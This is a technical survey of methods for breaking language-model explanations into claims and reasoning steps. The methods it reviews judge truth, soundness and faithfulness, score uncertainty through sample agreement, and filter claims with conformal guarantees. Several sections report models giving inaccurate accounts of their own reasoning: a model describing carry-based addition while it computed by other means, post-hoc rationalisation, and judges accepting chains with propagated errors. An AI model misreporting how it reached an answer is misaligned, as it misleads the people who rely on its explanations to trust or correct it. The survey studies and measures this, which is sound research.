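# Breaking language model explanations into parts to assess faithfulness and uncertainty

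## What it means to break an explanation into parts

A language model can give reasons for its answers. Someone who asks one whether a news report is true gets a verdict and, on request, a paragraph arguing for it, and may use that paragraph to decide whether to trust the verdict. An explanation is any text that gives such reasons, whether the model writes it before or after the answer. An explanation written step by step before the final answer is usually called a chain of thought. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, studies written explanations alongside highlights, which mark the input words that weighed most in a prediction. Unlike a highlight, a written explanation makes statements, so it can contain false claims or faulty inferences. The model may also have reached its answer by another route, even if every sentence in the explanation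 is true and every inference is correct.

A reader who judges the text as a whole tends not to distinguish these failures. Researchers therefore split explanations into pieces small enough to test one at a time. They can then check whether each piece is true, whether it follows from what came before, and whether the model used it. A good result on one check is only weak evidence about the other two.

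### How a model comes to write its reasons

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and everything written so far. A decoding rule then picks one token, often with some randomness, so the same question can produce different explanations on different runs. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) traces the variability of a model's output to the prompt, the model's parameters, the token probabilities and the decoding rule.

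A language model generates the reasons it gives in the same way as all its other text, and nothing in that process checks whether a sentence about the computation matches the computation itself. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, adds 36 and 59. They found features that work like a lookup table ("something near 36 plus something near 60") running alongside features for addition. When they asked the model how it got the answer, it described adding digit by digit and carrying, as in school. That is a good description of how to add, but it leaves out the lookup table.

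Barez and colleagues expect such mismatches. For 24 ÷ 3, a network may recall the result as a fact, place it in the eight times table and compute the division in parallel, but the written account is a single sequence and usually describes only one of these processes. They add that most of the evidence for such parallel processing comes from smaller models.

A chain of thought can still help produce the answer. One pass through the network does a bounded amount of computation, and writing out steps lets the model record an intermediate result and build on it (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring AI Reasoning*). An explanation written after the answer cannot have helped produce it, though it may still correctly describe what did. Fluency doesn't show whether a particular chain contributed to the answer, and a correct answer is only weak evidence that the steps are sound. *Evaluating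 Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) cites a 2024 benchmark in which faulty reasoning behind correct answers reached 51.8% on olympiad-level mathematics.

### Claims, premises and arrows

Take the question: it is summer in Australia, so what season is it in Canada? Suppose a model writes:

1. Australia is in the southern hemisphere.
2. Canada is in the northern hemisphere.
3. Seasons come from the tilt of the Earth's axis.
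4. The hemispheres have opposite seasons.

Answer: winter.

A claim is a statement in an explanation that a reader can judge true or false by itself. Each numbered line in the example is one claim, and so is the answer when written out as "it is winter in Canada". In longer explanations, a single step often contains several claims. A premise is a claim, stated or implicit, that a later step depends on. The question supplies one premise, "It is summer in Australia". An inference step goes from a set of premises to a further claim. The only obvious inference step in the example is the last, which combines the question's premise with steps 1, 2 and 4 to conclude that it is winter in Canada. Those premises entail the answer, meaning that it must be true if they are. Researchers often have a model score entailment from 0 to 1 instead of answering yes or no.

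A reasoning graph is a diagram of an explanation's parts, with claims or steps as nodes and arrows showing which support which. In the season example, the question and steps 1, 2 and 4 each have an arrow to the answer. If step 3 has an arrow to step 4, because the tilt is why the hemispheres have opposite seasons, then it connects to the answer through step 4. Without that arrow, step 3 is off-path, meaning that no chain of arrows leads from it to the answer.

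The extractor, the model or program that splits the explanation and draws the graph, makes this choice. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) uses an outside model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. Its instructions require a minimal set of supporting earlier steps for each step. They forbid the extractor to draw an arrow between two steps merely because both concern the same topic, or to invent intermediate facts. Under these rules step 3 could go either way. Strictly, the tilt of the axis entails opposite seasons only with a further premise, that one hemisphere leans towards the sun while the other leans away. An extractor that treats step 4 as a familiar fact needs no support for it and leaves step 3 off-path. One that reads step 4 as a conclusion will probably link the two, as a reader who knows some astronomy would. A score that counts off-path steps as waste would then be either a quarter or zero for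 the same explanation. Human annotators have the same trouble. Lee and Hockenmaier mention a truism about parts and wholes that one dataset marks as a necessary step and another as unnecessary.

Papers also differ in what the parts of the graph represent. In *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), an arrow can stand for an inference or for a restatement of an earlier claim. In *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), each node holds a sub-question, its answer and the evidence for it, and an arrow means that the later question needs the earlier answer. The second paper also states that the graph is an output artifact, not the model's hidden reasoning. "Off-path" describes a step's place in one reading of the text, so step 3 could be off-path in the graph and still have influenced the model.

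### Plausibility, faithfulness and their neighbours

Most of this field starts from a distinction that Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) draw in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. They illustrate the difference with an imagined system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon do better with the highlights than without, because the sensible-looking ones accompany correct answers. Yet the highlights carry no information about which words the model relied on, so neither a reader's approval nor a user's improved performance is evidence of faithfulness. Sun treats usefulness as a separate quality, "utility". Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that people cannot judge faithfulness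 by inspection, since anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation.

They also argue that it makes more sense to judge how closely an explanation reflects what led the model to its answer than to label it faithful or unfaithful. Every explanation simplifies, so a determined critic will always find some input on which it doesn't match what the model did.

Lee and Hockenmaier note that "faithfulness" most commonly has a different meaning, consistency with the query and the previous steps. Consistency with the question or source text is better called groundedness, which also differs from truth. Suppose the season question comes with a passage on the Australian climate that never mentions Canada. Step 2 is then true but not grounded in the passage. If the passage instead comes from a misprinted atlas that puts Canada south of the equator, a step that copies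 this error is grounded but false.

Soundness is whether a step follows from acceptable premises, whatever the model computed internally. "Canada is a cold country, so it is winter there" goes from a true premise to a true conclusion and is unsound, because Canada is a cold country in July as well. An explanation can also be unsound through its premises. Change step 2 to "Canada is in the southern hemisphere" and the answer to "summer", and the answer does follow, but from something nobody should accept. (Lee and Hockenmaier and Nwadike and colleagues use "validity" for roughly this property; logicians reserve that word for whether the conclusion follows, true premises or not.)

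That last variant may still be faithful. If the model has its geography wrong and works from it, the text shows a real mistake in its reasoning, which is useful for debugging. The original four steps may be the unfaithful ones. They are true and they support the answer, but a model might have learned the pairing of Australian summer with Canadian winter from its training text, settled on "winter", and added the hemispheres afterwards. This is post-hoc rationalisation, in which an explanation justifies an answer the model had already settled on for other reasons. To check for it, Nwadike and colleagues propose changing a step that ought to matter and seeing whether the answer changes too. A related check, early answering, cuts the reasoning short at successive points to see whether the answer is already fixed.

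An explanation is complete if it mentions every factor that influenced the answer. Suppose the model did work through the hemispheres, but an association between Canada and snow also pushed it towards "winter". The four steps then describe one real influence and omit another. Barez and colleagues make completeness a condition of faithfulness, although they require only the causally important factors, not every internal computation. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that any account of a distributed computation in linear prose has to leave things out, so an omission may show only incompleteness. The disagreement matters a good deal for tests that plant a hint in the prompt and check whether the explanation mentions it. It seems best to distinguish incompleteness from unfaithfulness, because a missing factor does not make the stated factors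 false, although it is still serious because readers cannot safely predict the model's behaviour from the text.

Plausibility can vary independently of all of these. A geography teacher would find "Canada, snow, winter" unconvincing as an explanation, but it might be exactly how a small model reached its answer.

### What an uncertainty estimate is about

Many methods assign an uncertainty score to an explanation or its parts. The score may come from token probabilities, the model's stated confidence, or disagreement among repeated samples.

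Token probabilities are a by-product of generation. A common summary is entropy, which measures how widely the probability is spread over the possible next tokens:

$$H = -\sum_t p(t)\log_2 p(t)$$

If the model gives "winter" a probability of 0.9 and "summer" 0.1, the entropy is about 0.47 bits, compared with 1 bit for an even split. At the answer's position, entropy measures uncertainty about the answer given the explanation already written. After writing step 4, a model may give "winter" a high probability even if step 4 was doubtful. Within a claim, part of the entropy comes from uncertainty about wording. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris". A model can split its probability among these three without being uncertain about the capital. *Uncertainty quantification for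 trustworthy deep learning* (2026) points out that length also distorts the measurement. The probability of a sentence is the product of its token probabilities, so a longer sentence tends to score lower even if it is no more doubtful.

Stated confidence is the most flexible source because a user can ask about the answer, one claim, one inference step, or the whole explanation. But the replies barely vary. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Natural Language Explanations of Large Language Models* (2023) found that stated confidence in explanations averaged 94.46% over five datasets and was almost always close to 100%. Scores this uniform cannot separate good explanations from bad ones. Lin and colleagues' 2026 survey still lists systematic overconfidence as a common limitation.

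When a model is sampled repeatedly, the uncertainty measured depends on which parts of the samples are compared. Ten runs of the season question might all end in "winter", five by reasoning about the hemispheres and five by recalling that Canadians ski while Australians are at the beach. The final answers would show no disagreement, even though the explanations differ considerably. *Understanding the Uncertainty of LLM Explanations* (Da, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines uncertainty over the steps of all the sampled explanations together and measures it by the distance between their reasoning graphs. Another method is to count how many of the other samples support a single claim. To avoid counting differences in wording as uncertainty, researchers often group samples that entail each other and compute the entropy over the groups, called "semantic entropy". Even then, agreement shows only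 that the model is consistent, since all ten runs can make the same mistake.

Ou and colleagues compared 21 uncertainty methods on trivia, school mathematics and programming. The ranking varied by task, but two methods that score agreement among samples did best overall. The comparison tested how well the methods predict whether answers are correct. None of the three sources alone measures whether the model used a given step.

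The standard check on a confidence figure is calibration: of the claims that get 0.8, about 80% should be correct. It is tempting to calibrate each step and multiply the results to get confidence in the whole chain. Lin and colleagues, writing about agents that act over many steps, show with a coin why this fails. Let one fair coin decide two steps, so that both succeed on heads. A confidence of ½ is right for each, the product is ¼, and yet the pair succeeds half the time. If instead the first step succeeds on heads and the second on tails, the product is still ¼ and the pair never succeeds. For two steps with success probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ and correlation $\rho$,

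$$\Pr(\text{both}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Errors in steps 1 and 2 of the season example are probably correlated, since a model that confuses the hemispheres is likely to get both wrong. If each step has a 0.9 probability of being correct, multiplying gives 0.81, but the probability that both are correct could be as high as 0.9.

### Getting the parts out

One way to get the parts is to split the text after the model has written it. The simplest extractors cut at sentence ends or blank lines. Lee and Hockenmaier warn that the size of a step then depends on formatting the model learned in training, so one model's step may contain three of another's. A language model can do the splitting instead, and manual checks suggest that it separates claims fairly cleanly. *VetScore* (2026), which describes a system for checking long veterinary answers, reports problems in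 11 of 120 segments, mostly slight shifts of meaning, incomplete splits and unresolved words like "it". Correcting them changed the scores by an average of 0.07 in the affected segments and 0.006 across all 120. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two authors checked 410 extracted claims and found one that misreported the original and 13 that made no sense without the surrounding text.

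These checks cover claims in factual prose but not the arrows, where the problem in the season example arose. According to *The Warrant Gap* (2026), finer splitting can also remove context and add noise, and there is a tension between isolating a claim and restoring the context it needs. For example, "If it is summer in Australia, it is winter in Canada" is true all year. Splitting it into "it is summer in Australia" and "it is winter in Canada" produces two claims that are both false for part of the year.

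Another way is to ask the model for a structured explanation from the start. Da and colleagues first have the model list the sub-questions it would need to answer, then have it answer each one separately, then show it a few worked examples and have it link the answers into a graph. This removes much of the guesswork from extraction, but the model might never have raised those sub-questions unprompted, and the worked examples may influence the shape of the graph. Asking for structure can also change the reasoning itself, though not always for the worse. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites earlier work in which having models break a question into sub-questions before answering improved measured faithfulness.

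The model can also list, for each step, the earlier steps it depends on, so that no outside extractor has to decide whether step 3 supports step 4. But each listed dependency is itself a claim about the model and can be false. The model generates the list by the same next-token procedure as its account of carrying digits in 36 + 59. It may list steps 1, 2 and 4 as the basis for its answer, for example, and still answer "winter" after someone has reversed step 1.

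## Scoring each claim in an answer, and removing claims to meet an error rate

Truth is the simplest property of a claim to check, because the checker doesn't need to know how the model produced the claim. Researchers developed most of the methods on long factual answers such as biographies, where one claim rarely depends on another. The same methods apply to explanations, but the claims in an argument depend on each other, so deleting one can remove the support for others.

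Grading an answer claim by claim goes back to FActScore (Min et al., 2023). FActScore splits a model-written biography into short factual claims, has a language model check each one against the subject's Wikipedia article, and reports the share that the article supports.

Claim-level uncertainty methods are used when no such article is available. They split the answer in the same way, score each claim by how consistently the model repeats it, and combine the scores into a score for the whole answer. A high score is at best evidence that a claim is true. If Claude 3.5 Haiku explained 36 + 59 by carrying digits in all ten samples, every claim would get a high score, but the explanation would still leave out the lookup table.

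### Extracting claims that make sense alone

*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) lists five requirements for the claims an extractor takes from a sentence. Evidence must be able to settle each claim, the original sentence must entail it, and it must be of a size that the checker handles well. Together, the claims must cover everything checkable in the sentence. Each claim must also make sense by itself, with names in place of pronouns. For example, the extractor would have to add the names Canada and Australia to "It has the opposite season," but "The hemispheres have opposite seasons" needs no change.

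Extractors differ widely in how many claims they produce. Over the same six test settings, Magomere and colleagues found that one extractor produced an average of 1.66 claims per text and another, which uses FActScore's prompt, produced 22.92. Their own produced 8.14. The number matters because a common rule is to accept a sentence only if the checker accepts every claim in it. If a checker wrongly rejects 2% of true claims, independently of each other, it will reject about 15% of wholly true texts split into 8 claims and 37% of those split into 23. But very coarse splitting brings back the original problem of one verdict covering several facts.

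The manual check of 410 extracted claims comes from *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, a February 2026 comparison of claim-level methods by researchers at CVS Health. The check covered 15 answers. The two checkers also looked for facts that the extractor had missed and found only three.

### Counting support in repeated samples

To score a claim, the standard method puts the original question to the model several more times and looks for the claim in the new answers. With $m$ new answers $y_1,\dots,y_m$, the support for claim $s$ is

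$$\text{support}(s)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}p_e(y_j,s)$$

where $p_e(y_j,s)$ is the probability, according to a small entailment model, that answer $y_j$ entails the claim. Suppose nine of ten new answers to the season question place Canada in the northern hemisphere and two mention the tilt of the Earth's axis. The first claim gets a support of roughly 0.9 and the second roughly 0.2. Both are true. The tilt scores badly because most answers can do without it, so the score mixes doubt about a claim with how optional the claim is.

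One could avoid this by counting the answers that do not contradict the claim, which treats an answer that doesn't mention the claim as agreeing with it. The CVS Health researchers tried both methods, and counting the answers that entail the claim did better in all ten of their combinations of model and dataset. So, on average, a claim's absence from an answer is some evidence that the claim is false.

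Jiang and colleagues proposed a more elaborate score in 2024. They pool the distinct claims from all the sampled answers and draw a graph with claims on one side and answers on the other, with an edge wherever an answer entails a claim. (This is not a reasoning graph, and it has no arrows from premise to conclusion.) They then measure how central each claim is. Closeness centrality, the measure that worked best for them, is high when a claim is few steps away from everything else in the graph. For $m$ answers and $n$ distinct claims it is

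$$\text{closeness}(s)=\frac{m+2(n-1)}{\sum_{v\neq s}\text{dist}(s,v)}$$

The numerator is the smallest total distance possible, one step to every answer and two to every other claim.

Unlike a count of supporting answers, the graph score also rises when a claim appears alongside other claims that recur across the samples. For example, suppose claim A appears in all three answers, B in the first two, X only in the first and Y only in the third. X and Y each appear in one answer, but X shares its answer with A and B, while Y shares its answer only with A. The distances from X in the graph sum to 15 and those from Y to 17, so X scores 9/15 = 0.60 and Y scores 9/17 = 0.53.

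The credit adds little. The CVS Health comparison used Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick to write biographies for the 500 FActScore prompts and facts about 400 chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. Each prompt had one original answer and ten further samples, and Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the claims against Wikipedia. The table shows how well each family of scores separated true claims from false ones, measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true claim scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is chance. Each entry gives the range over the five models for the best variant in the family.

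| Score | Biographies | Science and geography |
|---|---|---|
| Support for the claim in other samples | 0.72–0.79 | 0.67–0.72 |
| Graph centrality | 0.73–0.80 | 0.66–0.72 |
| Consistency of answers to a question about the claim | 0.62–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Confidence the model states for the claim | 0.59–0.69 | 0.58–0.65 |
| Support for the whole sentence | 0.65–0.72 | 0.57–0.67 |

Plain support was the best score in three of the ten combinations and within 0.01 of the best in the other seven. It also takes much less computation than the graph, which requires a model to extract and merge the claims of every sample. Five samples are usually enough. Increasing the number of samples from one to three raised AUROC by 0.05 to 0.07, and going beyond five typically added less than 0.01. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the ranking of the methods is more likely to hold for later models than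 the exact numbers are.

A score that ranks claims well can still be badly calibrated. PageRank, another centrality measure, reached 0.69 to 0.77 on the biographies, but its values differed from the actual share of true claims by more than 0.6 on average. For plain support, the average gap was 0.10 to 0.15.

### Asking about each claim separately

Repeated samples can share a mistake. *IUQ* (Fan, Duan and Xu, 2026) describes a model that gets a historical figure's profession wrong and then writes a life story to match. Other samples contain the same mistake and similar invented life stories, so the false claims support one another. But when the researchers asked the model about the profession alone, its answers varied.

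This suggests turning each claim into a question and asking the model without showing it the rest of the text. The simplest version measures only whether the answers agree with each other, and it did poorly in the table above. The CVS Health researchers attribute this to the claims being so small. From "Katherine Ryan was an actor", an extractor might produce "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" She is also a comedian, writer, presenter and singer, so the model can give different answers that are all correct. "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" avoids that problem, but only by including the answer in the question. The full sentence lists all five professions, so a better question can be made from it.

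Fan and colleagues use the questions differently. Their method, Interrogative Uncertainty Quantification, goes through these steps:

1. Sample five long answers and split each into claims.
2. Write up to three questions for each claim and have the model answer each question several times in a separate session.
3. Have the model estimate what percentage of those answers contradict the claim or the claims before it. One minus the average is $F(c)$, which they call the claim's faithfulness.
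4. Carry each claim's contradictions forward to later claims, with a weight that shrinks with distance.

The last step gives claim $c_i$ the weight

$$W(c_i)=\sum_{j\le i}\bigl(1-F(c_j)\bigr)e^{-\lambda(i-j)}$$

so a contradicted profession early in a biography casts doubt on the career that follows. The final score combines this weight with the claim's support in the other samples. The printed formula multiplies the two, which would give zero uncertainty to a claim that no sample supports. That is presumably a slip, and it leaves the exact combination unclear.

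Averaged over six models, the method reached an AUROC of 0.864 on biographies, against 0.833 for plain support and 0.841 for closeness centrality. On LongFact, a set of prompts about more widely known topics, it reached 0.740, against 0.723 and 0.714. It used about 47% more tokens than the graph method, and the test covered only 50 people and 50 topics. Most of the gain seems to come from the contradiction check. When Fan and colleagues switched off the carrying forward on four models, the biography AUROC fell only from 0.856 to 0.849. A score built only from the token entropy of the separate answers did worse than plain support on both datasets, which fits the CVS Health result. Questions help when added to repeated samples but are a poor replacement for them.

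Their "faithfulness" measures whether what a model writes in the middle of a text matches what it answers when asked in isolation. A mismatch is a good reason to distrust the claim, but neither piece of text shows how the model arrived at it, so this property is different from faithfulness to what led the model to its answer.

### From scores to a shorter answer

One way to rate a whole answer is to average its claim scores. On the biographies, average support correlated at 0.56 to 0.73 with the share of true claims. Using the lowest score instead, on the theory that an answer is only as good as its worst claim, lowered the correlations by 0.10 to 0.17 on average. One doubtful claim is weak evidence of how many others are false, though a doctor might still prefer the lowest score as a warning.

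The scores are more useful for editing. Jiang and colleagues delete the low-scoring claims and have a model rewrite the answer from what remains. When the CVS Health researchers deleted the lower-scoring half of Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographical claims, the share of true claims rose from 72% to about 90%. They note that the edited text sounds more confident than the original and no longer shows where the doubts were, so their software also reports the deleted claims and their scores.

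But "half" was an arbitrary choice, and most answers can still contain an error even when 90% of claims are true. If each answer has ten claims and errors are independent, only about 35% of answers would have no errors. Someone who wants a given share of answers to contain no false claims needs a way to choose the threshold.

### Choosing the threshold from labelled answers

Conformal prediction is a general statistical technique for turning scores into guarantees. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) applied it to claims, and *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) describes and extends their method. The method requires a set of calibration answers in which somebody has labelled every claim true or false.

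Suppose the rule is to keep every claim whose support exceeds a threshold $t$. Take one labelled answer with five claims, whose supports are 0.95, 0.80, 0.71, 0.50 and 0.30, and let the third and fifth be false. The filtered answer is free of error once $t$ reaches 0.71, the support of the best-supported false claim. Call this the answer's error score, and let it be 0 when the answer has no false claims. Ten labelled answers might have these error scores, in order:

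0, 0.12, 0.20, 0.31, 0.35, 0.44, 0.52, 0.58, 0.71, 0.93

For $n$ calibration answers and a tolerated error rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the $k$-th smallest error score, where

$$k=\lceil(n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

and the brackets mean rounding up. For an 80% target, $k$ is 8.8 rounded up to 9, and the threshold is 0.71. A new answer arrives with claims at 0.96, 0.85, 0.74, 0.60 and 0.41. The first three stay.

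| Target share of answers without error | $k$ | Threshold | Claims kept out of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 | 0.44 | 4 |
| 80% | 9 | 0.71 | 3 |
| 90% | 10 | 0.93 | 1 |
| 95% | 11 | none | 0 |

The formula works because, if the new answer comes from the same source as the ten labelled ones, its unknown error score is equally likely to fall in any of the eleven positions when all eleven scores are ranked. The chance that it falls in the lowest nine is 9/11, or about 82%, and in those cases a threshold of 0.71 removes every false claim. The guarantee holds even when the support scores are bad, but more claims are then removed.

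The last two rows show the drawbacks of strict targets. At 90%, a single false claim with a support of 0.93 determines the threshold for every answer. At 95%, the threshold would be the eleventh of only ten scores, so only an empty output is guaranteed to meet the target. Setting any threshold at 95% requires at least 19 labelled answers.

### Keeping a claim together with its premises

Deleting claims one at a time does little harm to a biography, but it can ruin a derivation even when every remaining claim is true. Rubin-Toles and colleagues give an example in which the points (2, −5), (*p*, −14), (*p* + 2, −17) and (13, *q*) lie on a line and the task is to find *p* + *q*. The model computes the slope as −3/2 from one pair of points and as −9/(*p* − 2) from another, sets the two equal and correctly gets *p* = 8, but then makes an arithmetic error and gets *q* wrong. The ordinary filter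 removes the wrong claims but also removes the second slope, while keeping the step that sets the two slopes equal. The remaining claims are all true, but the reader can no longer see where one of the equations came from.

They therefore require more than true claims. They call an ordering of claims "coherently factual" if a reader can deduce each claim from the claims before it, the question and accepted background knowledge. This is close to soundness for the retained text as a whole. They deliberately leave "deducible" undefined, because a step that is obvious to a mathematician may not be obvious to a schoolchild. They rely on human annotators to judge it.

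To filter by this standard they use a deducibility graph, a reasoning graph whose arrows run from each claim to the claims that need it. GPT-4o draws it. The filter then works as follows:

1. Score each claim by how often it appears in five alternative answers.
2. For each possible threshold, select the claims that pass it.
3. Go through the selected claims in order and drop any claim with a missing premise, or a missing premise of a premise.
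4. On the calibration answers, find the point at which loosening the threshold first lets in a faulty set of claims, and set the threshold from those points with the conformal formula.

In the example, the step that equates the slopes now stays only if both slopes do. This could be wasteful, because removing one poorly supported premise also removes everything built on it. One version of the method therefore replaces each claim's score with the average of its own score and the median score of the claims that descend from it. If the second slope has a support of 0.4 and its descendants have 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2, its new score is 0.55, and it would survive a threshold of 0.5. The method uses the graph only to determine which claims stay together. Unlike some other methods, it does not calculate how much doubt passes from a premise to its conclusion.

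On competition mathematics problems, the graph-based filter kept close to 80% of the claims when 90% of the filtered answers were coherently factual, and nearly 90% of the claims when 85% were. At the strictest settings it still kept at least 40%. The ordinary filter missed its targets when judged by coherent factuality. Rubin-Toles and colleagues also gave the filtered text back to the model and asked it to complete the solution. With text from the graph-based filter at a 95% target, the model's error rate fell from 28% to 10%. With text from the ordinary filter it fell only to 26%, so the missing premises affected the model's solutions too.

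A coherent answer may still be incomplete. At the 90% target, 64% of the error-free outputs contained a correct final answer, the same rate as for the ordinary filter. The approach also needs material in which some claims follow from others. Attempts to draw deducibility graphs for FActScore biographies produced nonsensical results that contained cycles. Mathematics and science suit the approach better, and *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (Mo, Tan and Zhang, 2026) applies such graphs to science questions while the model is still writing.

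### How much the guarantee is worth

The proof assumes that the new case and the calibration cases are exchangeable, meaning that no ordering of them is more probable than another. A user breaks this assumption by calibrating on algebra and then asking about geometry, or by switching to a new version of the model after calibration. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025) measured how far thresholds drift in such cases in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*. They used ordinary thresholds, without the conformal formula, chosen to catch a given share of Llama 3 8B's wrong short answers to trivia questions. Semantic entropy missed the intended share by an average of 3.5 percentage points when they calibrated on other trivia questions, and by 7.3 points when they calibrated on school mathematics. For a method that asks the model whether its answer is true, the miss grew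 from 3.5 to 25.5 points. The pattern was less regular for GPT-4o mini, where semantic entropy did slightly better with the mathematics calibration.

Smaller changes of subject may be tolerable. In the CVS Health comparison, a support threshold tuned on science and geography lost less than 0.03 in F1 on biographies. F1 combines the share of true claims that the filter keeps with the share of kept claims that are true. This result suggests that the filter remains useful, but a conformal guarantee applies to a specific error rate, and a small shift is enough to invalidate it.

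The guarantee is also an average over all questions. Suppose 90% of questions are about famous people, and the filtered answers to them are free of error 99% of the time, while the rate for obscure people is 59%. The overall rate is 95%, which meets a 95% target, but a user who asks only about obscure people gets error-free answers just 59% of the time. Later work offers guarantees within chosen groups, but someone must choose the groups in advance and label enough answers in each.

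Empty answers also count as successes, since they contain no false claims, so a method can meet its target while leaving many answers empty. In *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Rehman and Yeh (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o mini on three sets of questions, using documents that the system fetched over several rounds of searching. Without filtering, 56% to 76% of answers contained only supported claims. Filtering with a 95% target raised this to 96% to 97%, but only 4% to 31% of the claims survived, and between half and nine tenths of the answers were empty. For GPT-4o mini on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, only 9.7% of answers had any claims left, and only 72% of those were free of unsupported claims.

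Part of this comes from the small calibration set. Rehman and Yeh used 30 labelled answers at a time. For a 95% target, the standard formula picks the 30th of 30 scores, so the worst answer sets the threshold. With 500 labelled answers, it would pick the 476th and ignore the 24 worst. Their claim score is also different, and probably weaker for this purpose, because it measures how similar a claim is to a relevant document, and a false claim can closely resemble a document. The contrast with mathematics, where 80% of claims were kept, therefore reflects differences in the score, the material and the target.

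A single labelling mistake can also move the threshold a long way. In the worked example, if the labeller overlooks the false claim with support 0.93 and the next-highest false claim in that answer has support 0.25, the threshold for the 80% target drops from 0.71 to 0.58. If the labeller instead marks a true claim with support 0.97 as false in the answer that scored 0.20, the threshold rises to 0.93. Such mistakes are not rare when models do the labelling. When the CVS Health researchers had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash grade the same samples, the two models agreed on 89% to 92% of claims. Rehman and Yeh had each model label claims from its own answers.

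Rubin-Toles and colleagues prove that if people label the filtered text directly, the promised minimum rate holds for any extracted graph, although a bad graph makes the filter delete the wrong claims. They also use a kind of label that takes less work, where annotators judge each claim on the assumption that its premises in the graph are true and sufficient. If the graph omits a premise, those labels can be wrong and the guarantee can fail. Ten graphs from GPT-4o differed from ideal graphs drawn by hand by an average of 1.8 edits. All ten met the conditions of the proof, compared with four of ten graphs from Llama 3.1 70B, but GPT-4o struggled with longer solutions.

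### Whether consistency scores only cluster outputs

Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection to the scores. They argue in *Position* that mainstream uncertainty methods are a form of unsupervised clustering. Semantic entropy groups the sampled answers explicitly, and graph methods do so indirectly, through the connections between samples. Clustering can show that answers are similar but not that they are correct, so a model that repeats the same falsehood in every sample looks certain.

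They add that the methods disagree about what is uncertain. On a set of science questions, they compared the 10% that each method rated most uncertain. For semantic entropy and a method that asks the model whether its answer is true, two lists of 100 questions would share only about 15, compared with about 10 by chance.

The best reply is that consistency, though it may differ from correctness, predicts it fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.7 to 0.9 for claims. Chen and colleagues answer that these averages come mostly from easy cases, where the model is both wrong and inconsistent, and that the method fails on the confident errors that do the most damage. This seems right, but it is a stronger argument against trusting a high score on any one claim than against using the scores to decide which claims to delete.

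Conformal filtering narrows the disagreement, and Chen and colleagues themselves recommend conformal prediction. The labels supply outside information that clustering lacks. If a model often repeats false claims very consistently, the calibration answers will show it, and the threshold will rise until little text is left. The user then at least learns that the scores are poor. But the filter still cannot distinguish a false claim from a true one when both have a support of 0.97, so it will keep both or delete both.

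## Checking each step against the premises it rests on

A false claim in a biography mostly does its damage alone. In a derivation, later steps build on the false claim, and they may do so without any mistake of their own. You, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains*, give an algebra example. The problem supplies the equation x/(3x − 7) = 2/5, and the model writes:

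1. x/(3x − 7) = 3/5.
2. So 5x = 9x − 20.
3. So x = 5.

Step 1 miscopies the problem, and step 2 gets the multiplication wrong (3 × 7 is 21). Step 3 follows from step 2, but the correct value of x is 14. Step 3 is a propagated error, a step that follows correctly from a false earlier step.

Whether to mark such a step as wrong is partly a matter of convention. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about sound recordings, counts a later step as correct if it only restates the current state of the reasoning, and as incorrect if it uses the earlier error to advance the reasoning, for instance by ruling out an answer. Other benchmarks label only the first error and ignore the steps after it.

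A language model that reads a whole explanation and judges every step can accept a step that relies on an earlier unsupported one. You et al. show this with chains of made-up rules, such as one that lets a model holding the symbol H3 derive AZ. One chain used a nonexistent rule to derive SG from AZ, then a real rule to derive C6 from SG. The judge rejected the first of these steps but accepted the second, although nothing supported C6 without SG.

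An error that runs consistently through a chain can be even harder to catch than an isolated one. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) edited 720 correct maths solutions and gave them to three judges. Two of the judges, DeepSeek V4-Flash and Qwen3.6, accepted 93% and 98% of the unedited solutions. Changing one number in the middle of the chain did not change those rates, while changing only the final answer cut them to 18% and 34%. When the same wrong answer also replaced the right one throughout the chain, acceptance rose to 25% and 54%. The third and smallest judge accepted most wrong answers in either form and did not show this rise. Taşaltı and colleagues did not check whether each altered number in the middle affected later steps, so some of those edits may have been harmless, but this does not affect the comparison between the two kinds of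 wrong answer.

### Showing the judge only the premises

Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, hide most of the chain from the judge. They first find each step's premises, defined as the smallest set of earlier steps that is enough to verify it. A chain in which each step is linked to its premises is a premise-augmented reasoning chain, or PARC.

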